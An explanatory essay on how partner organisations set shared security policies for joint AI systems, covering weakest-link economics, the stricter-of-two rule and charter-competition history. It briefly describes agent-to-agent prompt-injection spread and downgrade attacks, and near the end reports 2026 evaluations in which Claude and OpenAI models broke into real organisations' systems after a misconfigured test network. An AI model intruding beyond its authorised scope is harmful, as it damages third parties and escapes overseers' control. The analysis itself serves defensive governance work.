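# Shared security policies for joint AI systems: the pull towards the weaker partner's standard and the stricter-of-two rule

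## Who sets the security policy when organisations share an AI system

A joint AI system is one whose agents, tools or data belong to two or more organisations, none of which controls the whole. Examples include a retailer's ordering software that deals directly with a wholesaler's sales software, and a fraud-detection service that uses data from several banks. Each organisation has its *own policy*, the security rules for its own systems. These rules cover matters such as when a person must approve an action, what the system records and which data may leave the organisation. Once the systems connect, the partners also need a *shared policy*, the security and oversight rules for what they run together.

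Partners seldom have identical security rules, and strict rules cost money. They require staff to approve orders and storage for logs, and sales fall through while somebody waits for a signature. The risk is that the partners will settle on the less demanding policy. A *stricter-of-two rule* instead applies the more demanding of the two policies to whatever the partners share.

### A purchase between two agents

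Suppose a manufacturer's purchasing agent buys server hardware from a supplier's sales agent. Both are AI agents, meaning software built on a language model that plans and takes actions through tools, in repeated steps. The manufacturer requires a person to approve any order above $10,000 and keeps its agent's messages for a year. The supplier lets its agent close deals of up to $50,000 without human approval and deletes its messages after thirty days. The agents agree on a $30,000 order. The manufacturer can delay the order until one of its own employees approves it, but it cannot make anyone at the supplier review it. If a dispute starts in the third month, only the manufacturer's record of the messages will still exist.

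*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar hypothetical. A buyer authorises its agent to spend $20,000, realises partway through a negotiation of several days that it meant $10,000, and corrects the limit in its own access-management system. The agent, which checked its authority only at the start, closes the deal above the corrected limit. Because the deal crosses a company boundary, the buyer's practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process. There are two ways to prevent a repeat. The buyer can, on its own, make its agent ask for confirmation before committing. Or the marketplace can give every deal a cooling-off period, but this also binds sellers, who might prefer a sale to be final, so it has to be part of a shared policy that someone persuades them to accept.

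An organisation's data rules also stop at its own boundary. The MACH Alliance, an industry group, built a buying agent that negotiates with three sellers at once. MACH Alliance's *When your agent negotiates against someone else's* describes a test that blocks a new version of the software if any of the buyer's private figures appears in an outgoing message. The developers caught one figure being sent as "9.168k" and once in full-width digits. The test protects the buyer from its own agent's mistakes, but the seller's policy determines what the seller may do with a figure that gets through, unless the two have agreed otherwise.

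### How far one partner's control reaches

Reid and colleagues describe an agent as working in a loop in which it plans a step, acts, observes the result and repeats. The language model does the planning. Software around the model, which they call the harness, turns the model's text into actions such as a database query or an order, and returns the results to the model. The harness can also include approval checkpoints. In a joint system, whoever runs an agent also runs its harness. When the manufacturer's contract requires a person at the supplier to approve large orders, that checkpoint exists only if the supplier builds it.

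Staff at Gradient Institute wrote the framework for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, which published it in August 2026. They sort deployments into tiers by the minimum common governance that binds any two interacting agents.

Under *singular governance*, one organisation runs every agent. An insurer with an internal claims pipeline, for example, can set any rule and enforce it on every agent in the pipeline.

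Under *federated governance*, several organisations deploy agents into a shared environment and accept common rules, but each still governs its own agents. The manufacturer and the supplier fit this model if they trade under a standing agreement.

In *open environments*, agents meet unknown counterparties, with no common framework and no authority over the whole system. Reid and colleagues recommend treating every counterparty as untrusted. The supplier's sales agent would move into this tier if the company opened it to anonymous web visitors, even if the agent became no more capable, because the tier depends on where an organisation chooses to deploy its agent.

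Most of the trouble over shared policy arises in the federated tier, because partners there must write an agreement but have limited means of checking it. Neither company can inspect the design, settings or current state of the other's agent. Each company also keeps its own logs, identity records and monitoring, which do not fit together unless someone connects them. Reid and colleagues call this condition cross-organisational opacity and trace several failures to it. For instance, investigators cannot reconstruct a chain of actions that crosses the boundary, and no participant can test the combined system alone. Shared terms can also mislead, as when both companies use a field labelled "authorised", but one uses it to mean that a manager approved the order and the other that the agent had enough budget.

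Longer chains make this worse. Older standards for signing in across organisations, such as SAML and OpenID Connect, assume a stable human identity, a single login and trust already established between the organisations. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that agents break those assumptions when they create further agents on demand or acquire new abilities mid-session, and that a chain of actions may cross four or five trust boundaries. No single organisation can assemble or verify such a chain. Recent proposals have made progress on verifying agents' identities, but a shared policy must also settle how partners negotiate an agent's permissions and who is responsible for auditing, which those proposals leave open.

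A federated framework has two layers. The *agreement layer* is contractual and sets out what each organisation must do, how it must configure its agents, who is liable and how the parties resolve disputes. The *infrastructure layer* is the technical medium, including message formats, shared identity systems, and the monitoring and limits built into them. For example, the agreement can oblige both companies to keep records for a year, while the infrastructure can have each company cryptographically sign the record of its own agent's actions, so that neither can later alter it unnoticed. Reid and colleagues note that the signature commits the company to the record's accuracy but does not prove that the action happened.

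Communication protocols let agents exchange messages but do not specify when collaboration is appropriate or under what constraints. O'Reilly's *AI, A2A, and the Governance Gap* therefore proposes adding an "Agent Treaty", written as enforceable code, on top of these protocols.

Sometimes a mediating party sets the terms of the agreement and the other organisations must accept them or leave, as sellers do on a large online marketplace. In other cases the participants write the terms themselves, and each can refuse requirements it finds too expensive, so the shared policy can fall to the weaker partner's standard.

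### Bargains, weak links and races

For the $30,000 order, a stricter-of-two rule means people at both companies approve anything above $10,000, and both keep messages for a year. A *weaker-of-two outcome* is a shared policy set at the less demanding partner's level, here approval above $50,000 and deletion after thirty days. It is called an outcome because partners can end up with it without anyone proposing it as a principle, whereas they have to adopt a stricter-of-two rule or have someone impose it on them.

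Some of the literature on AI agents supports the stricter rule. The essay *Cross-Domain Governance* applies the more restrictive reading wherever two organisations' rules disagree, and Microsoft's *ADR 0008* (2026), a proposed software design, allows an action only if both organisations' policies allow it. The essay also warns that two organisations may each permit a transaction under incompatible conditions, leaving the transaction itself ungoverned.

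People often call any slide towards weak security a race to the bottom. The phrase covers at least three processes that need different remedies.

*A bargain at the lowest common standard* takes only one negotiation between parties who want to work together. The manufacturer wants the servers and the supplier wants the sale. Tighter approvals would take up the supplier's staff time on every order. Looser ones do the manufacturer no harm until something goes wrong, so they sign at $50,000. A *floor*, a minimum standard set outside the bargain that the partners cannot agree to go below, would change the result.

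*A weakest-link system* is only as secure as its least protected part, whatever the partners intended. Reid and colleagues describe attacks in which malicious instructions planted in text make the agent that reads them pass them on to the agents it deals with. Two companies could sign the strictest policy available and still suffer such an attack if one configures its agent carelessly. Better implementation and joint testing help, but renegotiating the contract may do nothing. Not every control in a joint system is a weak link. Shared data leaks if either company leaks it, but either company's approver can stop an oversized order. A lax partner therefore does more damage to confidentiality than to purchase approval.

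In a *race to the bottom*, organisations lower their standards in response to one another, to a level worse than they or others affected would choose together. The organisations are typically rivals, and the race can happen without any agreement between them. Reid and colleagues describe how this works when agents draw on a common resource. If one organisation configures its agents to hold back, others that do not will quickly extract more than it does. Their evidence comes from simulation. In an experiment by Piatti and colleagues, language models with neutral instructions managed a virtual fishery, a pasture and a pollution problem. They used up the resource in most rounds, although a sustainable strategy was available. Reid and colleagues conclude that voluntary restraint is not enough and that the shared framework has to enforce limits.

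Rivalry can affect a developer's safety policy. In February 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. That condition depends on what competitors are doing, whereas a buyer and a supplier set their shared policy by agreeing on a text.

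The processes can reinforce each other. A supplier that competes with laxer suppliers has a reason to refuse the manufacturer's approval rule, so competition among suppliers can make it harder for a customer to negotiate stricter terms. A contract between two partners can settle their own terms, but it doesn't change the competition among suppliers.

### The quarrel over corporate charters

The idea of a race to the bottom comes mainly from a dispute about American company law. A US company can take its charter from any state, wherever it does business. The charter creates the company and sets the basic rules between its managers and shareholders. States earn fees from charters. New Jersey loosened its law in the late nineteenth century and attracted many large companies. Delaware followed in 1899, and took the lead after New Jersey tightened its rules in 1913. Justice Louis Brandeis, dissenting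 in the Supreme Court case *Liggett v. Lee* (1933), described the contest between states as one of laxity.

William Cary, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, made the full argument in *Federalism and Corporate Law* (1974). Managers choose where a company incorporates, so states that want incorporation fees write laws that please managers, which harms shareholders. Cary called this a "race for the bottom" led by Delaware and proposed federal minimum standards.

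Ralph Winter replied in *State Law, Shareholder Protection, and the Theory of the Corporation* (1977) that Cary had left out the capital market. If Delaware let managers take from shareholders, investors would pay less for Delaware shares. The companies would then pay more for capital, and their low share prices would attract takeovers in which the managers might lose their jobs. On this view, managers have selfish reasons to pick good law, and states competing for their companies will supply it.

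The two accounts imply different effects on share prices, which Roberta Romano tested in *Law as a Product* (1985). If Cary was right, a company's shares should fall when it moves to Delaware. Romano found gains around the time companies moved. These gains are weaker evidence against Cary than they first appear, because companies often moved when they were about to sell shares to the public or start a series of acquisitions, and investors may have welcomed those plans more than the move itself. Later comparisons did not settle the matter. Robert Daines, in *Does Delaware Law Improve Firm Value?* (2001), found that investors valued Delaware companies more highly than comparable companies elsewhere. Guhan Subramanian, in *The Disappearing Delaware Effect* (2004), found the premium only among small companies, and not after 1996.

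Standards can also rise through competition. David Vogel called this the "California effect" in *Trading Up* (1995), after the state's car-emission rules. Congress allowed California to set tighter limits than the rest of the country. Manufacturers met them because they needed the Californian market, other states adopted them, and national limits later became stricter. Vogel found something similar in Europe, where German carmakers that already built cleaner cars for the United States supported stricter European rules, which would burden their competitors more than themselves. The effect needs a strict jurisdiction with a market too valuable to abandon. It also works best for rules about the product, since California can refuse a car that exceeds its limits much more easily than it can regulate how a foreign factory is run.

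Evidence from other fields is just as divided. David Wheeler, in *Racing to the Bottom?* (2001), found that urban air had become cleaner in China, Mexico and Brazil while they were attracting large amounts of foreign investment. A race to the bottom should have made it dirtier. Ronald Davies and Krishna Vadlamannati, in *A Race to the Bottom in Labor Standards?* (2013), found that countries' labour standards did fall together, and that the link between countries was stronger for enforcement than for the laws themselves.

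Some of this applies to joint AI systems, with adjustments. Winter's corrective depends on investors who can see a bad charter and mark down the shares. It should be weaker here because the approval settings inside a supplier's agent, unlike a charter, are not public, and customers who cannot see them cannot pay less for lax ones, at least until an incident exposes them. Vogel's mechanism looks more promising when the stricter partner is a large buyer whose business the supplier needs. Even then, a rule about how the supplier runs its agent is closer to a rule about a foreign factory than to an emission limit on a car. The labour findings also suggest checking what each partner enforces, not just the policy it signed. *Cross-Domain Governance* acknowledges that, under its own scheme, a partner could break the agreement by loading weaker rules than it promised, and nobody outside could detect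 it.

### What is known about AI partnerships

There is little direct evidence about how AI partners set their shared policies, partly because few such partnerships run agents on both sides. Reid and colleagues, who consulted people at online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and agent start-ups, report that as of mid-2026 most organisations were using agents either internally, to help staff, or in narrow customer-facing roles under tight restrictions. Systems of deliberately connected agents were rare even within a single company. Walmart uses agents from the firm Pactum to negotiate with its suppliers within set limits, but people negotiate for the suppliers. In freight, software agents from HappyRobot negotiate rates with carriers, which are also still mostly represented by people. Purchases between two agents are a short step beyond these systems, but there will be few shared policies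 to study until many companies make them.

*Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) comes closest to stating this worry explicitly, though it discusses agents rather than the organisations behind them. Some protocols let two agents negotiate how they will communicate. A hostile agent can claim to be incompatible with a secure format and persuade its target to use a less secure one, which security engineers call a downgrade attack. Ways to enforce a minimum level of security during such negotiations remain unexplored, and without them agents may "negotiate away safety guardrails to achieve consensus". By analogy, two procurement departments negotiating a shared policy could settle on the weaker of their two standards. The paper warns that this may happen between agents but does not measure how often it does.

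Others expect commercial interest to pull the opposite way. Tech Policy Press' *A Wakeup Call for Governance of Multiagent AI Interactions* likens unregulated agents to thousands of ships with no agreed lanes, and argues that firms have a clear long-term commercial incentive to align on safety. That may well be true without changing the policy that partners negotiate, because the benefits reach the whole industry over years, while a slower approval process hurts the supplier's sales team this quarter. The incentive's effect depends on whether the people negotiating a shared policy feel the long-term benefit, which probably differs between a hospital with a regulator watching and a start-up seeking its first large customer.

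The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo*, which announces the results of a workshop with the Brookings Institution, lists liability, insurance and procurement standards among the tools for encouraging responsible behaviour. Each would lead the partners to count some of the later cost of an incident when they negotiate, which could offset the immediate cost of a stricter rule.

The claim that partners sharing an AI system settle on the weaker policy is still a prediction from incentives, with some support from older, contested cases. A direct test would compare each control in the partners' own policies with the terms they signed, then check which terms both sides enforced. These contracts are usually confidential, and each company would hold its own enforcement logs, so a researcher would need both companies to cooperate, including the one with the laxer rules.

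## Two companies sharing one agent system: why the weaker standard can win

In an invented example, company A is a large retailer, company B is a small delivery firm, and their agents share customers' records to arrange deliveries. A leak at either company exposes all the records, so this is a weakest-link system.

The partners can run the system at one of three security levels. The yearly chance of a breach is 12% at level 1, 6% at level 2 and 3% at level 3. A breach would cost A $10m, B $2m and outsiders (mostly the customers whose records leak) $10m. Complying with levels 1, 2 and 3 costs A $0.1m, $0.3m and $0.5m a year, and B $0.1m, $0.4m and $0.8m. Before any of these costs, the partnership is worth $2.0m a year to A and $0.6m to B.

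A company's net gain is the partnership's value to it minus its expected breach loss and compliance cost. For A at level 1, that is 2.0 − (12% × 10) − 0.1 = 0.7. For B at level 3, it is 0.6 − (3% × 2) − 0.8 = −0.26.

| $m a year | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's net gain | 0.70 | 1.10 | 1.20 |
| B's net gain | 0.26 | 0.08 | −0.26 |
| A and B together | 0.96 | 1.18 | 0.94 |
| Outsiders | −1.20 | −0.60 | −0.30 |
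| Everyone | −0.24 | 0.58 | 0.64 |

A does best at level 3 and B at level 1. The two companies together do best at level 2, but level 3 is best when outsiders are included. At level 1 the partnership does more harm than good, because customers can expect to lose $1.2m a year and the companies gain only $0.96m.

B can prefer level 1 without being careless, because moving to level 2 would cost it an extra $0.3m a year and save it only $0.12m in expected losses. The same move would cost A $0.2m and save it $0.6m. A breach costs $22m in all, but B bears only $2m of that, so B's extra spending would mostly prevent losses to other parties.

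### Leaving, and competing for a partner

Suppose first that A and B have nobody else to work with and cannot pay each other. B will refuse level 3, because it would lose $0.26m a year. B can also threaten to refuse level 2, but if A holds firm, walking away would lose B $0.08m. So if A can make the final offer, it will offer level 2, and B should accept. If B can make the final offer, it will offer level 1, and A should accept because it would still gain $0.7m.

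B's threat becomes more serious if it has an alternative. If another customer would bring B more than $0.08m a year, B does better by refusing level 2.

Suppose several companies just like A want to work with B, which can serve only one of them, and they still cannot pay B for better security. If one offers level 2, a rival can offer level 1, which B prefers, and earn $0.7m instead of nothing. The others then have to match that offer or lose B. Only B gains from this race to the bottom. The winner earns $0.7m, but would have earned $1.1m if all the companies had held out for level 2.

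With side payments, the companies would compete by raising the payment instead of lowering the security level. The most any of them could leave B with before making a loss is 0.26 + 0.70 = $0.96m a year at level 1, $1.18m at level 2 and $0.94m at level 3. The strongest bid is therefore level 2 plus a payment. The race to lower security depends on the companies being unable to compete with money. That constraint may be fairly common inside large organisations, where a manager who wants a deal might find it easier to get a security requirement waived than a higher price approved.

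### When each company chooses its own level

The companies also have to carry out the policy they sign, and neither can see much of what the other does. Suppose A and B each privately choose a level of security, and the lower level determines the risk of a breach.

*From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) gave the standard model of this situation. A public good is something that benefits everyone in a group whether or not they contributed to it. Economists had usually assumed that the amount available is the sum of what people contribute. Hirshleifer considered cases where the amount is only as large as the smallest contribution, as when each person is responsible for one link of a chain, so any one person can limit what everyone gets.

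If B is at level 1, A faces a 12% breach risk whatever level it chooses. A's net gain is $0.7m at level 1, $0.5m at level 2 and $0.3m at level 3, so it drops to level 1 as well. B has no reason to move up, since level 1 is its best choice even when A is at level 3.

Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied the idea to computer systems. Let x₁ and x₂ be the two parties' efforts, and let P be the probability that the system works, which depends on the smaller effort. Party *i* values a working system at vᵢ and pays cᵢ for each unit of effort, so its expected payoff is

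P(min(x₁, x₂)) · vᵢ − cᵢxᵢ.

Each party has a preferred level of effort, at which the cost of slightly more effort equals the value it places on the added reliability (vᵢP′(x) = cᵢ). It will match its partner's effort up to that level but no further. Any pair of equal efforts, from zero up to the lower of the two preferred levels, is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither party gains by changing its choice alone. Varian expects the highest of these because both parties prefer it to the rest. It is also the only equilibrium if one party moves first and the other sees its choice.

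The party with the lower ratio of benefit to cost thus determines the reliability of the whole system. In the invented case, that party is B. Its preferred level is also the lowest available, so the only equilibrium has both companies at level 1. Moving first wouldn't help A, because B would still choose level 1 even if A committed to level 3.

The result depends on how the efforts combine. Varian finds that when reliability depends on the sum of the efforts, or on the largest one, the party with the highest benefit-cost ratio does all the work and the other free rides, benefiting without contributing. Approval of large orders can work this way. A would pay for an approver and B would rely on the same one, so the control would still exist.

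Security can still be strong when it depends on the weakest partner. Hirshleifer found that people contribute closer to the ideal amount under the weakest-link rule than when contributions are added together, because nobody can leave the work to others. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* by having people contribute in turn, and the results strongly confirmed the predictions. Varian shows that if all the parties are identical, the best equilibrium is what they would have chosen together. Two similar banks sharing a fraud-detection system may therefore disagree little about how secure it should be.

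The problem comes from differences between the partners. The effort that maximises their joint payoff satisfies (v₁ + v₂)P′(x) = c₁ + c₂, and lies between their two preferred efforts. If each partner chooses its own effort, they get the lower one. When there are more than two partners who value the system equally but have different costs, the average cost determines the best effort for the group, but the highest cost determines the effort they actually make. Adding partners makes the problem worse because it becomes more likely that one of them finds security very expensive.

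Partners may also be unsure of one another's costs. In *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, Barbieri and Malueg studied a weakest-link model in which each participant knows only its own cost. Even the best equilibrium was inefficient, although the participants started out in symmetrical positions.

### When security pays only if the partner is secure

A company would often gain something by going beyond its partner's effort, although in Varian's model it gains nothing. A's precautions would still protect it from an attack on its own machines, even if B left another way in.

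Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, analysed this with two airlines deciding whether to screen luggage for bombs. Screening removes the risk from bags an airline checks in itself, but not from bags transferred from the other airline, because there is no time to check those. In their example, an airline that does not screen has a 20% chance of losing a plane to one of its own bags and a 10% chance of passing on a bag that destroys the other airline's plane. A loss costs 1,000 and screening costs 185. Each airline's expected costs are as follows.

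| | Airline 2 screens | Airline 2 does not screen |
|---|---|---|
| **Airline 1 screens** | 185 each | Airline 1: 285; airline 2: 200 |
| **Airline 1 does not screen** | Airline 1: 200; airline 2: 285 | 280 each |

If airline 2 screens, airline 1 is better off screening too, because its cost is 185 rather than 200. If airline 2 does not screen, airline 1 is slightly better off not screening either, because its cost is 280 rather than 285. This gives two equilibria, one in which both airlines screen and one in which neither does, and both airlines prefer the first.

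The reason is that an airline can lose the plane only once. On its own, an airline would gain 200 from screening, which is the 20% risk multiplied by the loss. If its partner doesn't screen, it gains only 180, because a bomb in a transferred bag would sometimes destroy the plane even when screening caught one in the airline's own bags. Screening costs 185, so the airline would pay for it on its own but not with a partner that doesn't screen.

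Computer networks are a harder case because an infected computer can infect every other machine on the network, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Kunreuther and Heal's formula for the expected loss that *n* − 1 unprotected computers impose on a protected one is [1 − (1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹]L, where q is the chance that an infected computer infects another and L is the size of the loss. With the airline figures and ten computers, the expected loss is about 613. Protecting one machine while the other nine stay unprotected is worth only about 77, compared with 180 when there are two machines. As the network grows, the value of protecting one machine alone falls towards zero.

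When there are two equilibria, each company needs only credible assurance that the other has secured its side. If A can give that assurance, B will want to secure its own side too. A joint policy at the stricter level would suit both and need little enforcement. For airlines, Kunreuther and Heal suggest that an industry association could provide the assurance by requiring its members to screen bags and to refuse bags from airlines that do not.

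B's position in the invented case is different, because moving to level 2 costs it more than it saves even when A is fully secure, so assurance from A will not change its decision. The equivalent in the airline example is a screening cost above 200. Between 200 and 280, the airlines would be in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by not screening whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both screened. B is even less willing to move, because it prefers having both companies at level 1 to having both at level 2. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) extended the model to parties that differ from one another, as they probably usually do when a large company connects its agents to a small supplier's.

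### Blame that nobody can assign

B might choose differently if it had to pay for the harm its choice caused A. In the airline example, Kunreuther and Heal calculate that an airline liable for the damage its bags do to others would screen whenever screening cost less than 300.

The liability rule affects how much care each party takes. Under strict liability, whoever caused the breach pays, however careful it was. Varian shows that this does not generally produce the best effort in a weakest-link system, where both parties have to take care, because a party that expects full compensation from its partner has less reason to take care itself. A negligence rule does better. The court sets a standard of due care, and a party that falls below it pays the other's losses if the system fails. When one party meets the standard, the other's best response is to meet it too.

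Suppose A and B's contract sets level 2 as due care. If B stays at level 1, it can expect to pay 12% × $10m = $1.2m a year for A's losses, which cuts its net gain from $0.26m to −$0.94m. Its net gain at level 2 would be $0.08m, so it complies.

This assumes somebody can establish where the breach began. Kunreuther and Heal point to the bombing of Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988. The bomb was in a suitcase checked in at Malta and transferred at Frankfurt and London, and investigators needed many months of forensic work to identify the bag and trace its origin. They conclude that the cost of settling such disputes is a reason to leave each party to bear its own losses unless one was clearly negligent. Partly for this reason, insurers normally pay for their own client's losses, whoever caused them. An agent system run by two companies may be no easier to investigate, since each company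 holds only its own logs.

In the invented case, staying at level 1 is worth an extra $0.18m a year to B, so B will move to level 2 if it thinks there is more than a 15% chance that A could prove the fault and collect the full $10m. But B may not be able to pay that much. If it would have less than $1.5m left after a breach, even certain blame would not make it comply. Money paid to A also would not compensate the customers, who would have to bring their own claims and may find it harder than A to show which company leaked their data.

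### A partner that cannot comply

B may be unable to meet some levels at any price. Its agent software might have no way to pause for human approval, or B might have nobody who could run a monitoring system. Money from A cannot fix that by next month. If B can manage only level 1, A has to choose between gaining $0.7m at that level and gaining nothing without the partnership, so it will be tempted to grant an exception. When costs to outsiders are included, that exception costs $0.24m a year more than having no partnership.

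Practical help can work where cash does not. If A lent B its monitoring tools and this cut B's cost at level 3 from $0.8m to $0.5m, B's net gain would rise from −$0.26m to $0.04m and B would stay. But A would need to know that B's difficulty was real. It is hard to tell from outside whether a supplier cannot comply or would rather not, and B does better at level 1 if A believes the excuse.

### Applying the stricter-of-two rule

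Suppose each company's own policy is the level it likes best, which is level 3 for A and level 1 for B. The stricter-of-two rule selects level 3. B then loses $0.26m a year and leaves unless A pays it at least that much.

A can afford to pay B the minimum, since it gains $1.2m at level 3 and would keep $0.94m after the payment. The two companies and outsiders would together gain $0.64m, the best result in the table. If A will not pay, or its purchasing rules forbid it, the partnership ends and everyone gets zero. That is still better overall than level 1, which produces a combined loss of $0.24m, but much worse than level 2, which both companies would have accepted. A rule that breaks up a partnership can therefore prevent a harmful deal or a useful one, depending on what the partners would otherwise have agreed.

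With free side payments and no binding rule, the partners choose level 2 because it gives them the most to divide, $1.18m compared with $0.94m at level 3. If they had adopted the stricter-of-two rule themselves, they would have a reason to agree to waive it and share the extra $0.24m.

Their agreement still ignores outsiders. Going from level 2 to level 3 would cost the partners $0.24m a year and save their customers $0.30m, but nobody in the negotiation is paying for the customers' safety, so the partners stop at level 2. Side payments still achieve most of the possible improvement by removing the disagreement between A and B, since going from level 1 to level 2 accounts for $0.82m of the possible $0.88m.

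The stricter-of-two rule gives the best level in this case partly by luck. It gives level 3 because A has a lot to lose, and A's losses happen to be as large as the outsiders'. If a breach cost outsiders less than $8m, level 2 would be best for everyone and the rule would be too strict. If both companies had little to lose, the stricter of their two policies could still be too weak.

### Whether a partner gains by lying

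A shared rule might also tempt partners to misstate what they want. If B knows that A will ask for level 3, B might ask for a level further from 3 than it really wants. A well-known theorem shows that, under certain conditions, partners gain nothing by doing this under the stricter-of-two rule.

The theorem applies when the options lie on one scale and preferences are *single-peaked*, meaning that each party has a favourite level and, on each side of it, prefers levels closer to it. A ranks the levels 3, 2, 1 and B ranks them 1, 2, 3, so both fit. With three levels, only rankings that put level 2 last do not fit. Real security policies often cannot be ranked on one scale, as when one company is stricter about approvals and the other about records.

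A rule is *strategy-proof* if no party can get a result it prefers by misreporting its preferences. Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, identified the rules that have this property, treat the parties alike and never choose an option when all the parties would prefer the same alternative. Each of these rules adds some fixed ballots, one fewer than the number of parties, to the parties' favourite levels and chooses the median, or middle value. Later writers call the added ballots "phantom voters". Moulin proved the theorem for a continuous scale, and Weymark (2011), in *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences*, showed that it holds for any set of two or more options on a line, including a short list of security levels.

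With two partners, the rule takes the median of their preferred levels and one phantom vote. If the phantom vote is fixed at level 3, the median is the higher of the partners' two levels, which is the stricter-of-two rule. If it is fixed at level 1, the median is the lower of the two. If it is fixed at level 2, the result is level 2 unless both partners want something stricter or both want something looser.

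Under the stricter-of-two rule, you never gain by lying about your favourite level. If your favourite is at least as strict as the level your partner reports, telling the truth gets you your favourite. If your favourite is laxer, telling the truth gets you your partner's level. Reporting anything laxer than your partner's level doesn't change that, and reporting anything stricter takes the result further from what you want. The argument for the weaker-of-two rule is the same with the directions reversed.

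Averaging the two companies' reported preferences can give a company a reason to misreport its own. Suppose the scale is continuous, a company's true favourite is 2 and its partner reports 3. If the company reports honestly, the average is 2.5, but it can get the 2 it wants by reporting 1.

The theorem is no reason to prefer the stricter rule, because the weaker-of-two rule passes the same test. The case for the stricter rule has to rest on the harm that weak security does, especially to outsiders. With many partners, the stricter rule has another drawback because the most demanding partner decides for everybody. Nakada and Yoshimura (2026) show in *Peak-Robust Voting Rules* that, with an odd number of voters, only the ordinary median prevents extreme votes from affecting the result while also satisfying efficiency and a condition about majority support.

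Strategy-proofness also doesn't stop the partners from misreporting together if one can pay the other. The survey *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) notes that these rules resist manipulation by groups as well as by individuals, but that result assumes no payments between members. If B pays A between $0.10m and $0.34m to declare level 2 as its policy, and B also declares level 2, both are better off than at level 3.

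### What changes when a partner can leave

Moulin's theorem assumes that the parties will share whatever the rule selects, but a company can usually decline a partnership. Jackson and Nicolò (2001), in *The Strategy-Proof Provision of Public Goods under Congestion and Crowding Preferences*, studied cases where parties can be left out and each prefers more participants. Their examples include countries agreeing on a pollution standard and companies adopting a common technology.

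With two parties, only three kinds of rule remain both strategy-proof and efficient: taking the higher of the two favourites, taking the lower, or letting one particular party decide. A phantom vote in the middle no longer works, because both parties might prefer no deal to the compromise. Each of the three remaining kinds of rule sometimes requires a party to take part when it would rather leave, so Jackson and Nicolò conclude that somebody has to enforce participation.

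They also show that the freedom to leave can give a party a reason to lie. In their example, one party wants a level of 0 on a scale from 0 to 1, but cares most about having a partner. The other wants 1 and will join only at 2/3 or above. The first party picks the lowest level that keeps its partner, which is 2/3. If the second is truthful about wanting 1 but falsely claims that it will leave below 3/4, the first picks 3/4 instead.

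B can do the same. It gains $0.08m at level 2, but A cannot see B's accounts. If B says that level 2 would lose it money, and A believes it, A's best offer is level 1 and B gets $0.26m. The stricter-of-two rule would stop B from gaining by misreporting its favourite level, but not from gaining by falsely threatening to leave. Cantala (2004), in *Choosing the level of a public good*, studied a related problem in which the parties can opt out but don't mind how many others take part. In that setting, strategy-proof and efficient rules can let the group shrink when somebody opts out. That is little use to A and B, because their partnership ends if either one leaves.

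### The race moves to the companies' own policies

The largest gap in the stricter-of-two rule is that it takes the two policies it compares as given, although each company writes its own policy and can change it.

Suppose the several companies like A that want to work with B must all follow a stricter-of-two rule, and still cannot pay B. A company whose own policy is level 3 cannot win B, because the rule would impose level 3 on the partnership and B would lose money. If the company lowers its policy to level 2, the rule selects level 2 and B gains $0.08m. A rival then lowers its own policy to level 1, the same as B's, so the rule selects level 1. All the companies have obeyed the rule, but the result is the same as without it, and everyone including outsiders is $0.24m a year worse off than with no partnership.

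This is consistent with Moulin's theorem, which compares what a company gets from different reports when it is certain to share the result. Here the company's policy also affects whether it gets a partner. A company that prefers level 3 may still declare level 1 to avoid losing B to a competitor.

How far the race goes depends on what it costs a company to lower its own policy, because lowering it to win B also weakens all the company's other systems. Suppose each of A's other systems has the same breach risks, breach costs and compliance costs as the one it would share with B. Lowering the policy from level 3 to level 2 then costs A $0.1m a year on each of them, and lowering it from level 3 to level 1 costs $0.5m. If A has one other system, it would still go down to level 1 if it had to, since the partnership would bring in $0.7m. If it has two, level 1 would cost $1.0m, so A would go no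 lower than level 2, which costs $0.2m and brings in $1.1m. If its rivals were in the same position, the race would stop there.

A start-up with no other systems to protect would have no such reason to stop, so it could declare level 1 and win B from the larger companies. An association like the one Kunreuther and Heal propose could help if its members refused to connect with anyone below level 2, but B could still work with a company outside the association. A floor would bind the start-up too, so it could not win B by declaring level 1.

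Large companies can also make their policies easier to lower. A could keep level 3 for its internal systems and write a separate, weaker policy for systems it shares with partners, or put the partnership in a subsidiary with its own policy. The rule would then compare B's policy with one that A had written for the partnership. To prevent this, the rule would have to compare the policies that each company applied to its comparable internal systems before the negotiation began, and someone other than the two partners would probably need to check them.

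## AI developers and outside testers: the breaches of 2026

Before releasing a model, AI developers often ask an outside organisation to measure how well it can hack. A common test is a *capture-the-flag* exercise, in which the model must break into a machine on a simulated network and retrieve hidden information. The developer supplies the model, usually with some safeguards switched off so that the test measures its full ability, and the tester supplies the network and targets. This is a joint AI system because neither organisation controls all of it. Its shared policy has to specify whether the test network can reach the internet, who checks this, and who watches the model while it works.

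In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into real organisations' systems during such tests. All four developers were using the same tester, the Tel Aviv security company Irregular. The breaches could have come from a weak shared policy or from poor execution of an adequate one, and these problems need different remedies.

### One error, four developers

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) gives the fullest account. Irregular ran the test environment. Anthropic told the Claude models in its prompt that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but Irregular's machines did have access. Anthropic blames a "misunderstanding" between the two companies and says neither knew of the open connection until July. Three Claude models mistook real systems for part of the exercise and used basic techniques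 to break into three organisations.

In *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models*, OpenAI (2026) described a similar failure on 4 August. Irregular had meant to isolate the test, and the models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

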